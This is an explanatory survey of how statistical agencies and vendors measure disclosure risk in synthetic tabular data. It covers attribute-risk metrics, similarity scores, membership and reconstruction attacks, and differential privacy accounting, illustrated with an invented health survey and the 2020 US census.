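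Templ and colleagues applied RAPID to the Adult dataset, an extract of US census records that is a common benchmark. They generated five synthetic versions of its 32,561 training records with synthpop's trees. As the intruder's model, they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. About 72% of people exceeded the default threshold, but fewer than 5% exceeded a threshold of 0.9.

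Raab and colleagues also used the Adult data, in a version with almost 50,000 records, and got a DiSCO figure of 2.1% for income. They assumed an intruder who knew only age, occupation, race and sex, whereas Templ and colleagues' intruder knew about a dozen attributes. DiSCO also requires the matching synthetic records to all have the same income value, while RAPID's default requires only 30% of the possible improvement over the overall share. Both figures are correct, but an agency that computed only one would get a very different impression of the file depending on which it chose.

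RAPID also flags some people by chance. In simulations with 1,000 records, Templ and colleagues varied how strongly the key variables predicted a disease. RAPID rose from 0.25 with no signal to 0.97 with a very strong one. The 0.25 suggests that a model fitted to noise makes some confident predictions, and some of them turn out right. Templ and colleagues propose repeatedly shuffling the sensitive values among the records, recomputing RAPID each time, and choosing a threshold at which the real result clearly exceeds the shuffled ones.

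### General patterns and personal data

A correct guess may come from a general pattern rather than from the target's own record. In the Polish survey, 89% of respondents answered no to a question about working abroad. DiSCO counted 2,605 of the 5,000 respondents as disclosed on this question, but 2,482 of them had answered no, which anyone could have guessed without seeing the file.

Comparing the synthetic file with the confidential one does not solve this, because the same pattern inflates both figures. Raab and colleagues have the software warn the agency when one answer accounts for most of the apparent disclosures, or when a single key variable largely determines the answer, for example when nearly all 19-year-olds are single. The agency can then exclude those cases. In the Adult data, DiSCO for country of birth fell from 13.55% to 0.08% after they excluded "United States".

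They also tried counting only guesses that rest on a single synthetic record. This cut the figure for working abroad from 53% to 20%, but they abandoned it as a general rule because it misses real disclosures, such as when several people with the same key variables share a sensitive value. The exclusions therefore depend on someone's judgement about what an intruder would already know. Reiter expects intruders to know more in future, since anyone can buy or look up a great deal about other people. He suggests that agencies might one day treat basic demographic facts as public, publish them unaltered, and synthesise only the sensitive answers.

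RAPID handles the working-abroad problem because it subtracts the overall share of each answer, but it does not subtract patterns that link the key variables to the answer. Education and occupation predict income throughout the Adult data, so a synthesiser that preserves this relationship, as it should, will produce a high RAPID score even if it has copied no records.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* recommends comparing an attack's accuracy on people whose records were used to fit the synthesiser with its accuracy on people whose records were not. The agency sets aside a holdout set of real records before fitting the synthesiser, then runs the same attack on both groups. Only the extra accuracy on the people whose records were used counts as disclosure.

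Two people from a larger version of the invented survey show how the methods diverge. Suppose 60% of all respondents relapsed, and so did about 90% of the male teachers from Harbour:

| | Harbour teacher, relapsed | Northfield vet, did not relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents with the same answer | 60% | 40% |
| Intruder's probability for the true answer | 90% | 90% |
| RAPID score | 0.75 | 0.83 |
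| Average probability for similar people in the holdout set | 88% | 45% |
| Extra accuracy from being in the data | 2 points | 45 points |

RAPID flags both the teacher and the vet. The holdout comparison does not flag the teacher, because the intruder could have predicted his relapse almost as well if the teacher had never answered the survey. For the vet, half of the intruder's confidence came from her own record.

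The worst-case Bayesian measure gives a similar result, though it is calculated differently. The intruder in this measure knows every record except the teacher's, including those of the other teachers. If the intruder initially considers relapse and no relapse equally likely, only the effect of the teacher's own record on the synthesiser can change those odds. That effect is tiny when the file contains many similar teachers, so the intruder's estimate of the probability of relapse stays near 50%.

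A Bayesian estimate of attribute risk can be lower than CAP. For the teacher, the Bayesian estimate would be about 50% and CAP about 90%. Which is higher depends on the starting probabilities, and the two measure different things. This undermines a proposal in *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Yu, 2025), a literature review that Statistics Canada published as the author's own view. Yu suggests using Bayesian estimates as an upper bound on attribute risk and CAP as a lower bound, because the Bayesian intruder knows so much more.

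The holdout comparison leaves fewer records to fit the synthesiser, and Templ and colleagues object that its result depends heavily on how large and representative the holdout set is. A person with a rare occupation, such as the only vet in the data, may also have no comparable record to hold out. In practice the agency compares average accuracy across all the records, and one badly exposed person among 10,000 hardly changes an average. Models also nearly always predict the data they were fitted to slightly better than new data, so the agency has to decide how large a gap between the two it will accept.

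### Recommendations, and files with many variables

For the consensus framework, 13 privacy specialists voted on 11 recommendations over three rounds in 2024 and agreed on ten. They concluded that no existing metric for identity disclosure works for synthetic data. An intruder who finds a unique row resembling someone may learn nothing true about that person's sensitive answers, although the row may reveal that the person was in the data. The panel therefore recommends measuring attribute disclosure and membership inference.

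For attribute disclosure, the panel would treat a file as unacceptable only if an intruder's accuracy on insiders is both too high and too far above the accuracy on outsiders. In its example, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores of 0.9 for insiders and 0.6 for outsiders are a concern. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 have the same gap but are not a concern, because an intruder who does worse than chance has learned nothing useful.

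The panel also wants agencies to test every record rather than a group chosen in advance as vulnerable. This fits Reiter and Mitra's finding that most of the people they matched did not have rare combinations. Yu warns that averages understate the risk to outliers, such as Walmart in a file of grocery stores, so an agency that tests every record should look at the highest individual results as well as the average.

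The panel recommends representing what the intruder knows by choosing key variables and trying every combination of them. Assuming that the intruder knows every attribute can make a file look safer than it is, though many developers of synthetic data believe this assumption is the worst case. The panel tested it with membership attacks on ten health datasets and found that the more attributes the intruder tried to match, the less often a synthetic record agreed with a real one on all of them. Two of the 13 members disagreed with relying on key variables, partly because the choice is subjective. For example, a single "diagnosis" column may include both a person's obesity, which acquaintances may know about, and the same person's rare kidney disease, which they may not.

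Yu found little agreement on what value of any measure is safe, and no way to convert one measure into another. The review therefore mostly recommends steps to take before measuring: rounding or capping extreme values in the real data, merging small categories, and limiting the synthesiser, for instance with a minimum leaf size for trees. Yu also recommends labelling the file clearly as synthetic, because respondents who see a record much like their own may believe the agency has published their real data, even if the resemblance is a coincidence. An agency can delete replicated uniques from the synthetic file for the same reason, and Raab and colleagues cite a case where this reduced accuracy very little.

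Software has made the measures easier to run. The R package *riskutility* offers more than 30, including CAP and RAPID. But Reiter objects that researchers have demonstrated the principled measures only on files with few variables. The methods for partial synthesis assume an intruder who knows a few attributes, such as the three in the youth survey. As of his 2023 review, no agency had calculated the probability of correctly guessing sensitive values for a file with many variables that it was preparing to release, because the computation is so demanding. Even the North Carolina example, with just 14 variables, was manageable only because the researchers ignored nearly all of the 8.7 million possible records.

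RAPID partly meets the objection, since it takes seconds on 10,000 records and does not need a table of every combination. However, it tests one sensitive attribute at a time, for one assumed set of key variables. Reiter counts around 600 synthesised variables in the SIPP file, and different intruders will know different ones. Trying every combination of key variables, as the panel advises, would take 1,048,575 attacks for 20 variables and more than a billion for 30.

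## Attack tests and similarity scores for tabular synthetic data

Trying every combination of key variables is impractical for a wide table, so many companies that sell synthetic data software compare whole records instead. Their software passes a synthetic file if its records are no closer to the training data (the real records the synthesiser learned from) than a holdout set is. Computer security researchers prefer to attack the file by trying to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The same file often passes one test and fails the other.

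### Similarity scores

Companies mostly use three scores. The software computes each one for the synthetic records, then again for the holdout records, and compares the results:

| Score | What the software computes | The file passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | Share of records that exactly match a training record | The share is no higher than for the holdout set |
| Distance to closest record | Distance from each record to the nearest training record, then the 5th percentile of those distances | The 5th percentile is no lower than for the holdout set |
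| Nearest neighbour distance ratio | Distance to the nearest training record divided by distance to the second nearest, then the 5th percentile | The 5th percentile is no lower than for the holdout set |

For categorical data, the distance between two records is usually the number of columns in which they differ. A ratio near zero means that a synthetic record is much closer to one real record than to the next, which suggests that the real record is an outlier. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the software company Gretel, also describes a simpler rule, under which a file counts as safe if no more than 50% of its records are closer to a training record than to a holdout record.

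*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) reviewed what 12 synthetic data companies had published about their products. All 12 used similarity scores or related filters, and five did not offer differential privacy. The scores are quick to compute and don't make the data less accurate. Customers can also cite the scores as evidence that they comply with privacy law, although no established standard connects the scores to the law.

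A harmful file can easily pass these tests. Suppose the health office generates 1,000 records, so that the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance. The file could contain near copies of the 49 most unusual respondents without affecting that figure, and because the copies aren't exact, the identical match share wouldn't change either. Ganev and De Cristofaro give a simpler example, a file that reproduces the holdout set exactly. It passes all three tests because the two sets of distances are the same, yet it publishes the real records of everyone in that set.

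Similarity scores can also make a harmless synthetic file look risky. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that when many real people have similar records, synthetic records will be close to some of them whether or not any particular person's data was used.

### A membership attack, step by step

A membership attack measures how much one person's record changes the output. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, published an early systematic test of this kind for synthetic tables. If the target were the Northfield vet from the invented survey, the attack would work like this:

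1. The attacker obtains reference records from the same population as the confidential data and draws many training sets from them, each the size of the real one.
2. The attacker fits the synthesiser to each set, generates synthetic files and labels them "without the vet".
3. The attacker adds the vet's record to each set, fits the synthesiser again and labels the new files "with the vet".
4. The attacker summarises each file by features such as column averages, counts of each value or correlations between columns, and trains a classifier to tell the two labels apart.
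5. The attacker runs the classifier on the released file.

The synthesisers in steps 2 and 3 are called shadow models, because they imitate the one that produced the release. To test the attack, the office runs it on files for which the correct answer is known. Suppose the office makes 500 files with the vet's record and 500 without. If the attack labels 400 of the first group and 50 of the second as "with", its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Stadler and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first to get the attacker's advantage, here 0.7. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Auditors can also convert the two rates into a lower bound on epsilon.

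Many researchers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen file made with the target's record than to a randomly chosen file made without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Outliers and averages

Stadler and colleagues tested three synthesisers on Texas hospital records and the Adult census data, using training sets of 1,000 records and ten shadow models. They attacked five randomly chosen people and five outliers in each dataset. The randomly chosen people were almost perfectly safe. But the attacker's advantage was above 0.2 for four of the five Texas outliers with every synthesiser, and above 0.995 for one outlier with CTGAN, a neural network.

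The researchers could not predict who would be exposed. One of the synthesisers draws every column independently, so it should lose all the relationships between columns. On the Adult data, the attacker's greatest advantage against it was 0.36 using simple summary features and above 0.68 using correlations, and the most exposed person differed between the two. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, likewise found that no single attack was best across synthesisers and datasets. An agency therefore learns little from one failed attack about whether others would succeed.

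The tests also exposed a fault in software that was supposed to be differentially private. Two of the Texas outliers remained almost unprotected, although the guarantee should have kept the attacker's advantage below about 0.11. The software read the possible categories and the range of each amount directly from the confidential data, without adding noise. When the researchers supplied this information separately, most of the outliers received the guaranteed protection.

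Averaging over all records would hide most of these failures, as it does in the holdout comparison. Steier and colleagues describe a commercial grading scheme with this weakness. It simulates many attacks on a mixture of training and holdout records, averages the results, and generally gives a grade of "Excellent" if accuracy and precision (the share of the attacker's "yes" answers that are right) are both below 0.5.

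### Files that pass and still leak

Similarity scores might still be useful if riskier files tended to get worse scores. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested this with three synthesisers and three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they attacked 100 records they expected to be vulnerable. They used 1,000 shadow models for each target and measured the attack on 1,000 further synthesisers, half of them trained on data that included the target's record.

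In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic file passed all three similarity tests. But in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. The highest failure rate was 12%, for a Bayesian network (a model that links the columns through conditional probabilities) fitted to UK census data. Even there, the attack worked about as well on the files that passed as on the full set. In the combination examined most closely, the average distance to the closest record did not correlate with a target's AUC.

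The most exposed person in the Adult data shows why the scores failed. This person is the only one whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN was trained on this person's record, 92% of the synthetic files contained that country, and when it was not, none did. As with the synthetic vet, the value's appearance reveals that the real record was in the training data. A distance score gives the country no more weight than any other column, and the synthetic records that contained it weren't the closest to the real person's record.

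The researchers then attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, the Bayesian network with the Adult data. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Many of these people were not among the 100 records chosen as vulnerable, which supports the recommendation in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* to test everyone. Testing everyone takes a lot of work, because this attack has to be built separately for each target.

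Yao and colleagues also attacked 20 files from diffusion models, which generate records by gradually removing random noise. All 20 files had passed the distance test. For each file, they tried to distinguish 200 training records from 200 records not used in training. In most files, an attack based only on the generated data identified more than 5% of the training records with no false positives. This is worrying, but with only 200 non-training records per test, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. That rate would matter in a population where non-participants greatly outnumber participants.

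### Reconstructing records from the scores

Similarity scores can reveal confidential data, because the software calculates them from the real records. Some companies show customers the scores for every file the customers generate. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that a customer who can see these scores can use two requests to test whether someone's record is in the training data. The customer generates a file and requests its identical match score, then adds the person's record to the file and requests the score again. If the number of matches has risen, the record was in the training data. In their test on one outlier, this attack was always right and took under a second. Three earlier attacks on the same person had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95, depending on the synthesiser, and took between one and 124 hours.

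A second attack, *ReconSyn*, recovers whole records without knowing any of them in advance. The attacker generates a large sample, looks for small, isolated clusters where outliers are likely to be, and submits records from those clusters for scoring. Each score normally covers a whole file, but the attacker can work out the distance for a single candidate by submitting it with, say, 100 copies of a common record whose distance is already known. The attacker then changes candidates that nearly match one column at a time until the distance reaches zero, which means the candidate exactly matches a real person's record.

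*ReconSyn* recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data across five datasets. On the full Adult data, generating and submitting candidates found at most 5% of the outliers for four of the five synthesisers, and the column-by-column search raised this to at least 78%. Fitting the synthesisers with differential privacy made little difference, because the scores were still computed from the real records with no noise added. On a smaller version of the Adult data, the attack still recovered over 95% of the outliers.

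Ganev was working for one of the 12 companies at the time. Of the two companies the researchers contacted, one has since stopped offering filters alongside differential privacy, and the other has added differential privacy but kept the scores.

The attack depends on querying the model repeatedly, up to 5,000 times. When the researchers had only one file and its scores, they recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smaller Adult data, and most of their guesses were wrong. They recovered none in the other datasets. An agency that calculates the scores privately and publishes one file is not exposed to this attack, but it still can't rely on the scores to judge whether the file is safe.

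### Testing the file or the model

Statistical agencies test the synthetic file because that is what they publish. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, argue that assessments of commercial products must also cover the model that generates the data. Until about 2022, companies typically fitted a model, generated one file and discarded the model. Many now let customers query the model, generate as many files as they like and ask for particular kinds of record, for instance to correct an imbalance in the data.

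For the Dutch respondent, the synthetic file did not contain the telltale country in 8% of cases, even though the person's record was in the training data. An agency could look for such values and publish a file that has none. If users can instead keep requesting records from the model, the country will probably appear eventually, and they can deliberately ask for rare cases.

Ganev and De Cristofaro connect this to the three risks that European regulators expect anonymisation to control: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring new facts about someone. They propose testing each risk with attacks on the model, and note that the European Data Protection Board has recommended considering direct access to a model when judging whether it is anonymous. They favour differential privacy because it limits what the fitted model can contain, so further sampling adds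 no risk. Similarity scores, by contrast, require a new calculation on the real data for every synthetic file, and two files from the same model can score quite differently.

The argument applies less to an agency that publishes one file and keeps the model private. Yu notes that much of the research on attacking generative models assumes an attacker who can use the model, which is usually unavailable when an agency releases synthetic data. The consensus panel recommends reporting risk both for individual files and across several files from the same model, but accepts that the specific file may matter most when deciding whether to release it. Shadow-model attacks don't fully measure that file's risk, because their error rates are averages over many files from the synthesiser. The agency also needs to check the file it has chosen for giveaways like the Dutch record.

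### How much a successful attack matters

Some statisticians doubt that these attacks threaten many people in practice. Stadler and colleagues assume an attacker who has the target's complete record, knows which synthesiser the agency used, and holds thousands of similar real records. Steier and colleagues, who recommend membership attacks, call the last assumption "arguably unrealistic". Attackers with less information do worse. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the synthetic table. Its best AUC was 0.599, and at a 10% false positive rate it identified 22% of the training records.

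Experiments also tend to use equal numbers of participants and outsiders, while in most real populations outsiders are far more common. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore calculate precision from the share of the population that is in the data (p), the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

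precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The effect is large unless the false positive rate is zero:

| Attack | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early attack on an image classifier (TPR 99%, FPR 3.06%) | 97% | 78% | 25% |
| *MIA-EPT* (TPR 22%, FPR 10%) | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| Looking for the Dutch respondent's country (TPR 92%, FPR 0%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The UK census file that Yao and colleagues used is a 1% sample. If *MIA-EPT*'s error rates stayed the same on a sample of that size, 98% of the people it flagged would be false positives.

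Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations were reliable, which they define as precision of at least 95% when 10% of the population is in the data. No attack was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that had not overfitted its training data. All these attacks were on classifiers, which predict labels, so the counts don't transfer directly to synthesisers. The limit on computation is also strict, since it rules out any attack that needs two or more extra models. Ganev and De Cristofaro fitted between 500 and 2,000 synthesisers to run their comparison attacks, and the slowest took about five days.

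Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, makes the more basic objection that unless the data cover a whole population, an intruder cannot be certain that a matching record belongs to the target rather than to someone similar. In the third row of the table, for example, the false positive rate was zero because the Adult data contain only one person from the Netherlands. The United States has many people from the Netherlands, and any of them might have been in the sample. If the data do cover everyone, as in a census, the intruder already knows that the target took part. Jebreel and colleagues call this the "membership paradox".

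The paradox is less convincing when the population is defined by something sensitive. A file on everybody treated for alcohol dependence in one district would cover its population completely, but the neighbours wouldn't know who belongs to it. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that revealing membership is harmful in such a case. For a general survey, where Reiter also doubted there would be any harm, a successful attack is better understood as a sign that individual records influence the output too much.

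The consensus panel, whose report Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote, points out that the usual tests don't measure the harmful case well either. If the training data describe people with HIV, the holdout set does too, so the test assumes an intruder who already knows the target's diagnosis. The panel simulated a dataset of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. The dataset included 46% of the city's 2,172 young people with HIV, but only 0.3% of all 322,835 young people in the city. The attack's precision could therefore be much lower when the panel drew targets from all young people instead of only those with HIV. The lower precision protects people who resemble many others, but it does little to protect the vet.

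## Differential privacy accounting for synthetic releases

An attack test can show that one attack fails against the Northfield vet's record, but a better attack may follow. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much her record can change the output, and so limits every attack that uses the output, including ones nobody has thought of. The protection comes from noise, which makes the data less accurate. An agency therefore has to track how much protection the noise provides and how much each new release reduces it.

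### The definition

Let M be the whole procedure that turns confidential records into a release. M must involve chance, so that the same records can produce different outputs. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one unit, such as the vet's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

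Suppose S is the set of all synthetic files that contain a female vet in her late fifties from Northfield. If the real vet had not taken part in the survey, perhaps 2% of the files the office might generate would contain such a record by chance. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, her participation can raise that to at most about 5.4%, because e^1 is about 2.72. The same limit applies to the effect of leaving her out. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together.

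The term δ is a small extra probability allowed on top of the ε limit. The crude synthesiser would need a large δ. It never produces a Northfield vet unless a real one took part, so the first term on the right is zero whatever the value of ε, and δ must be at least the probability that a vet appears when one did take part. For the Dutch respondent in the Adult data, whose country revealed the record in 92% of files, δ would have to be at least 0.92.

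A δ that looks small can still be too large. An office that published one real record, picked at random from 500, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/500, but would certainly expose someone. Ponomareva and colleagues note that, for this kind of reason, practitioners often set δ below one over the number of units. They consider ε below 10 a reasonable choice and ε below 1 strong protection.

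The meaning of a reported ε also depends on how D and D′ may differ. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a record, and others cover replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee when it covers replacements.

### Generating records from noisy tables

The most successful practical methods for tabular data follow a pattern that Ponomareva and colleagues call "select-measure-estimate". For the invented survey of 500 people, with columns for age, occupation and relapse, it might work like this:

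1. The health office selects a few tables of counts (margins) that the synthetic file should reproduce, here age by occupation and occupation by relapse.
2. It measures them by counting the real respondents in each cell and adding random noise from a bell curve, here with a variance of 10, so that a typical error is about 3 people.
3. It estimates a probability for every combination of age, occupation and relapse, choosing probabilities that fit the two noisy tables as closely as possible without going below zero.
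4. It draws synthetic people from those probabilities.

Part of the second table might look like this:

| Occupation | Relapsed, real | Relapsed, noisy | Did not relapse, real | Did not relapse, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46 | 43.8 | 21 | 25.1 |
| Nurse | 30 | 31.6 | 38 | 34.9 |
| Vet | 0 | 2.7 | 1 | −1.9 |

The counts for teachers and nurses remain useful, but the noise is too large for the count of one vet to be. Any synthetic vets in the file will probably have relapsed, although the real vet has not. Noise alone can create synthetic vets, so their presence doesn't show that the original data contain one. The office must list "vet" as a possible occupation without consulting the data, or the list will reveal her presence. The faulty DP software that Stadler and colleagues tested made the mistake of consulting the data.

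The office never measured age against relapse, so the synthetic file links them only through occupation. If relapse depends strongly on age among nurses, that pattern disappears. More tables would preserve more patterns but leave less of the budget for each. When Raab split a budget of 10 equally among 55 tables, each received about 0.18.

Some algorithms use the confidential records to choose which tables to measure. AIM, for example, repeatedly selects the measurements that would most improve the current estimate. Because these choices depend on the records, the algorithm must add noise to them as well and count their privacy loss toward the total. If an expert picks the tables in advance from general knowledge, the selection adds no privacy loss.

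### Free samples and costly refits

Once the office has the noisy tables, it can generate a million synthetic people from them instead of 500 with no additional privacy loss. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition. For any result of a later calculation, the noisy tables that lead to it form a set S, and the definition already limits how much the probability of S can differ between D and D′. The calculation therefore cannot separate D from D′ better than the definition allows.

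An agency can publish the parameters of a differentially private synthesiser and let users draw as many files as they like, because the parameters are already part of the protected output. With ordinary synthesis, publishing the fitted parameters can increase disclosure risk. In Reiter and Mitra's youth survey, it doubled the number of correct matches.

If the office goes back to the confidential records, however, and measures the same tables again with fresh noise, an intruder can average the two versions. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise from 10 to 5, which makes the vet easier to detect. Each new measurement therefore adds to the privacy loss, and the rule for adding up these losses is called composition. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that commercial products add to the privacy loss when customers retrain a DP model on the sensitive data. Every step of training a language model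 under DP adds to it in the same way.

Composition gives a smaller total privacy loss when each person's data goes into only one synthesiser. If the office fits one synthesiser to Northfield residents and another to Harbour residents, for example, the overall privacy loss is the larger of the two synthesisers' losses.

### A worked budget

The simplest way to combine several releases is to add up their ε values and their δ values. The totals give a valid upper bound on the privacy loss, but they overstate it more with every release. Many agencies and developers therefore track privacy loss with ρ instead, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP).

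The zCDP definition limits how much the probability distributions of M's output on D and D′ can differ, as measured by the Rényi divergence. This divergence has an order, λ, and higher orders give more weight to outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than the other. M satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence of order λ is at most ρλ for every λ above 1.

If one unit can change the measured numbers by a distance of at most Δ, Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Adding or removing one respondent changes a single cell of each table by 1, so a table with noise variance 10 has ρ = 1/20, or 0.05, and the two tables together have ρ = 0.1. Measuring one table twice and averaging the results halves the variance to 5, which gives ρ = 1/10, the same as adding 0.05 for each measurement.

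The office can convert its total into the more familiar form at the end:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8. One release with ρ = 0.1 therefore costs 0.1 + 2√1.38, or about 2.45. If the office refits the synthesiser to the same respondents every year, the account grows like this:

| Releases | Total ρ | ε converted from total ρ | ε from adding 2.45 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
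| 1 | 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.52 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5.10 | 9.80 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8.43 | 24.51 |

Both columns describe the same noise. The total in the last column is larger because each separate conversion to ε discards information, and simple addition also raises δ. Even with the more careful accounting, the total privacy loss grows each time the office uses the same people's records, and it does not fall over time.

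The conversion from ρ to ε is somewhat loose. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, applied three published formulas to one part of the US census and got values of ε between 17.14 and 17.90 from the same ρ and δ. An agency that reports only ε should therefore say how it calculated ε, and preferably publish ρ too.

### From epsilon to an attacker's odds, and back

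Suppose the neighbour has some initial belief that the vet took part, expressed as odds. By Bayes' rule, and ignoring δ, seeing the release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The table gives the highest belief the neighbour could reach:

| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2.45 | 92.1% | 10.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

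These limits hold even for a neighbour who knows every other record in the survey, and real attackers will usually learn much less than the limits allow. But at ε = 10 the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, so anyone who calls that value reasonable is relying on how actual attacks perform.

The guarantee does not stop guesses based on general patterns, such as the one about the Harbour teacher.

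The definition limits an attack's error rates too. If S is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "yes, this person took part", the attack's true positive rate (TPR) can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging this turns the results of an attack into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack with a true positive rate (TPR) of 10% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% implies that ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3, if δ is negligible. The hypothetical attack in the previous section, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, implies that ε is at least ln(8), or about 2.1. An auditor also calculates a lower bound from the attacker's "no" answers, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and uses the higher of the two bounds.

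These bounds help catch mistakes. If the health office claims ε = 2.45 but an attack achieves 20% true positives at 1% false positives, ε must be at least 3.0, so either the software or the accounting is wrong. A low bound does not show that both are correct, because the attack may have been weak.

Auditors also have to allow for sampling error. With 500 test files of each kind, a false positive rate of 1% means only five false positives. Taking the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval for each rate reduces the lower bound on ε from 2.3 to about 1.2. Showing that ε exceeds a large value takes more test files, because the auditor has to measure a tiny false positive rate.

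### Whose data counts as one unit

A small ε offers little protection if it applies to too small a unit of data. In a table with one row per person, the row is the natural unit. When people contribute many records, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting all of a user's records together wherever possible. For example, a customer may mention the same bank account number in several conversations with a banking assistant, and a model may memorise the number even if each conversation is protected separately.

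An agency can convert a guarantee for one record into a weaker one for several. Under zCDP, if the privacy loss for one record is bounded by ρ, the bound for a group of k records is k²ρ. In the worked release, a respondent who appears in the file twice has ρ = 0.4 and ε = 5.10. If the file includes all four members of a family and the office wants to protect a fact reflected in all their records, ρ rises to 1.6 and ε to 11.0. The formula gives no useful limit for a group as large as all the outputs of one AI model.

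The office could instead make the family, or a whole hospital, the unit from the start. It would then need enough noise to hide an entire unit, and many units to hide it among. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the best current methods for training language models under DP typically need tens of thousands of units. A company may have that many users, but few projects could recruit that many hospitals.

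Even a "per-user" guarantee usually protects an account rather than a person. Some people have two accounts, and some families share one. A relative's illness may also come up in conversations from five accounts. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that protection weakens gradually in such cases, so a person with two accounts might have an ε of 2 rather than 1.

### What the accounts leave out

*Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) describes an ideal in which an agency sets one privacy budget and keeps its entire publication plan within it. In practice, the stated ε often covers only the final run of the final algorithm.

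Privacy accounting often omits tuning. Suppose the office fits its synthesiser with 20 different settings, each at ρ = 0.1, and publishes the file that looks best. A cautious account would include all 20 runs, which gives ρ = 2 and ε = 12.5 instead of 2.45. Choosing the best file by comparing it with the real data would add to this total. The office can avoid most of this extra privacy loss by tuning on public data or on an older survey of other people.

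The privacy accounting should also include quality and privacy scores computed on the real records. Vendors could add noise to the similarity scores they show customers, but Ganev and De Cristofaro object that every newly generated file would then use more of the privacy budget. Vendors could no longer offer unlimited data, one of their main selling points.

Seeman, Reimherr and Slavkovic (2022), in *Formal Privacy for Partially Private Data*, note that most organisations have already published statistics without DP, and that nobody has settled how to reconcile those with later DP releases about the same people. If the health office published exact relapse rates by district last year, adding noise to this year's release doesn't undo that disclosure.

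### Why partial synthesis falls outside the definition

Partial synthesis publishes some true values on purpose. Suppose the health office replaces the age and occupation of every respondent but keeps the real answers about relapse, and that 200 people did not relapse. The published file will always contain exactly 200 "no" answers. If the vet had answered "yes", it would always contain 199. Taking S as the files with exactly 200, the definition requires:

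1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No value of ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, which gives no protection. Adding more noise to age and occupation makes no difference. Seeman and colleagues explain that DP can guarantee a finite total privacy loss only if every informative output passes through a DP procedure.

The office can still make a weaker promise about the values it replaces, given the values it publishes. Seeman and colleagues define one such promise, which requires the office to first state how closely the published values might be related to the protected ones. If the office allows for very strong relationships, few or no methods can meet the requirement. If it assumes weak relationships, the promise fails whenever that assumption is wrong.

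Agencies that publish exact totals alongside noisy ones face the same conflict. The US Constitution requires the Census Bureau to publish state populations exactly as counted. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) proves that the Bureau's 2020 method satisfies zCDP only if the comparison is restricted to datasets that agree on all the exact totals.

They also show how misleading the resulting numbers can be. They calculated the ε the Bureau could have claimed if it had protected the 2020 census by swapping households between areas. Swapping half of all households across counties within a state gives an ε of 16.42. Swapping only 5% of them, between blocks in the same small neighbourhood and among households of the same size, gives 11.37. The second ε is lower, even though that method moves fewer people over shorter distances, because it leaves many more local totals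 exact and so the guarantee covers less information.

### The 2020 US census

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls the census arguably the highest-stakes use of formal privacy so far, because the counts determine election districts and the distribution of public money. The algorithm resembles the three-step method above. It adds noise to counts for the nation, the states and smaller areas down to single blocks, then searches for a set of person and household records that fits the noisy counts and the exact totals. The Bureau tabulates its official results from those records, so the published tables come from a kind of synthetic microdata.

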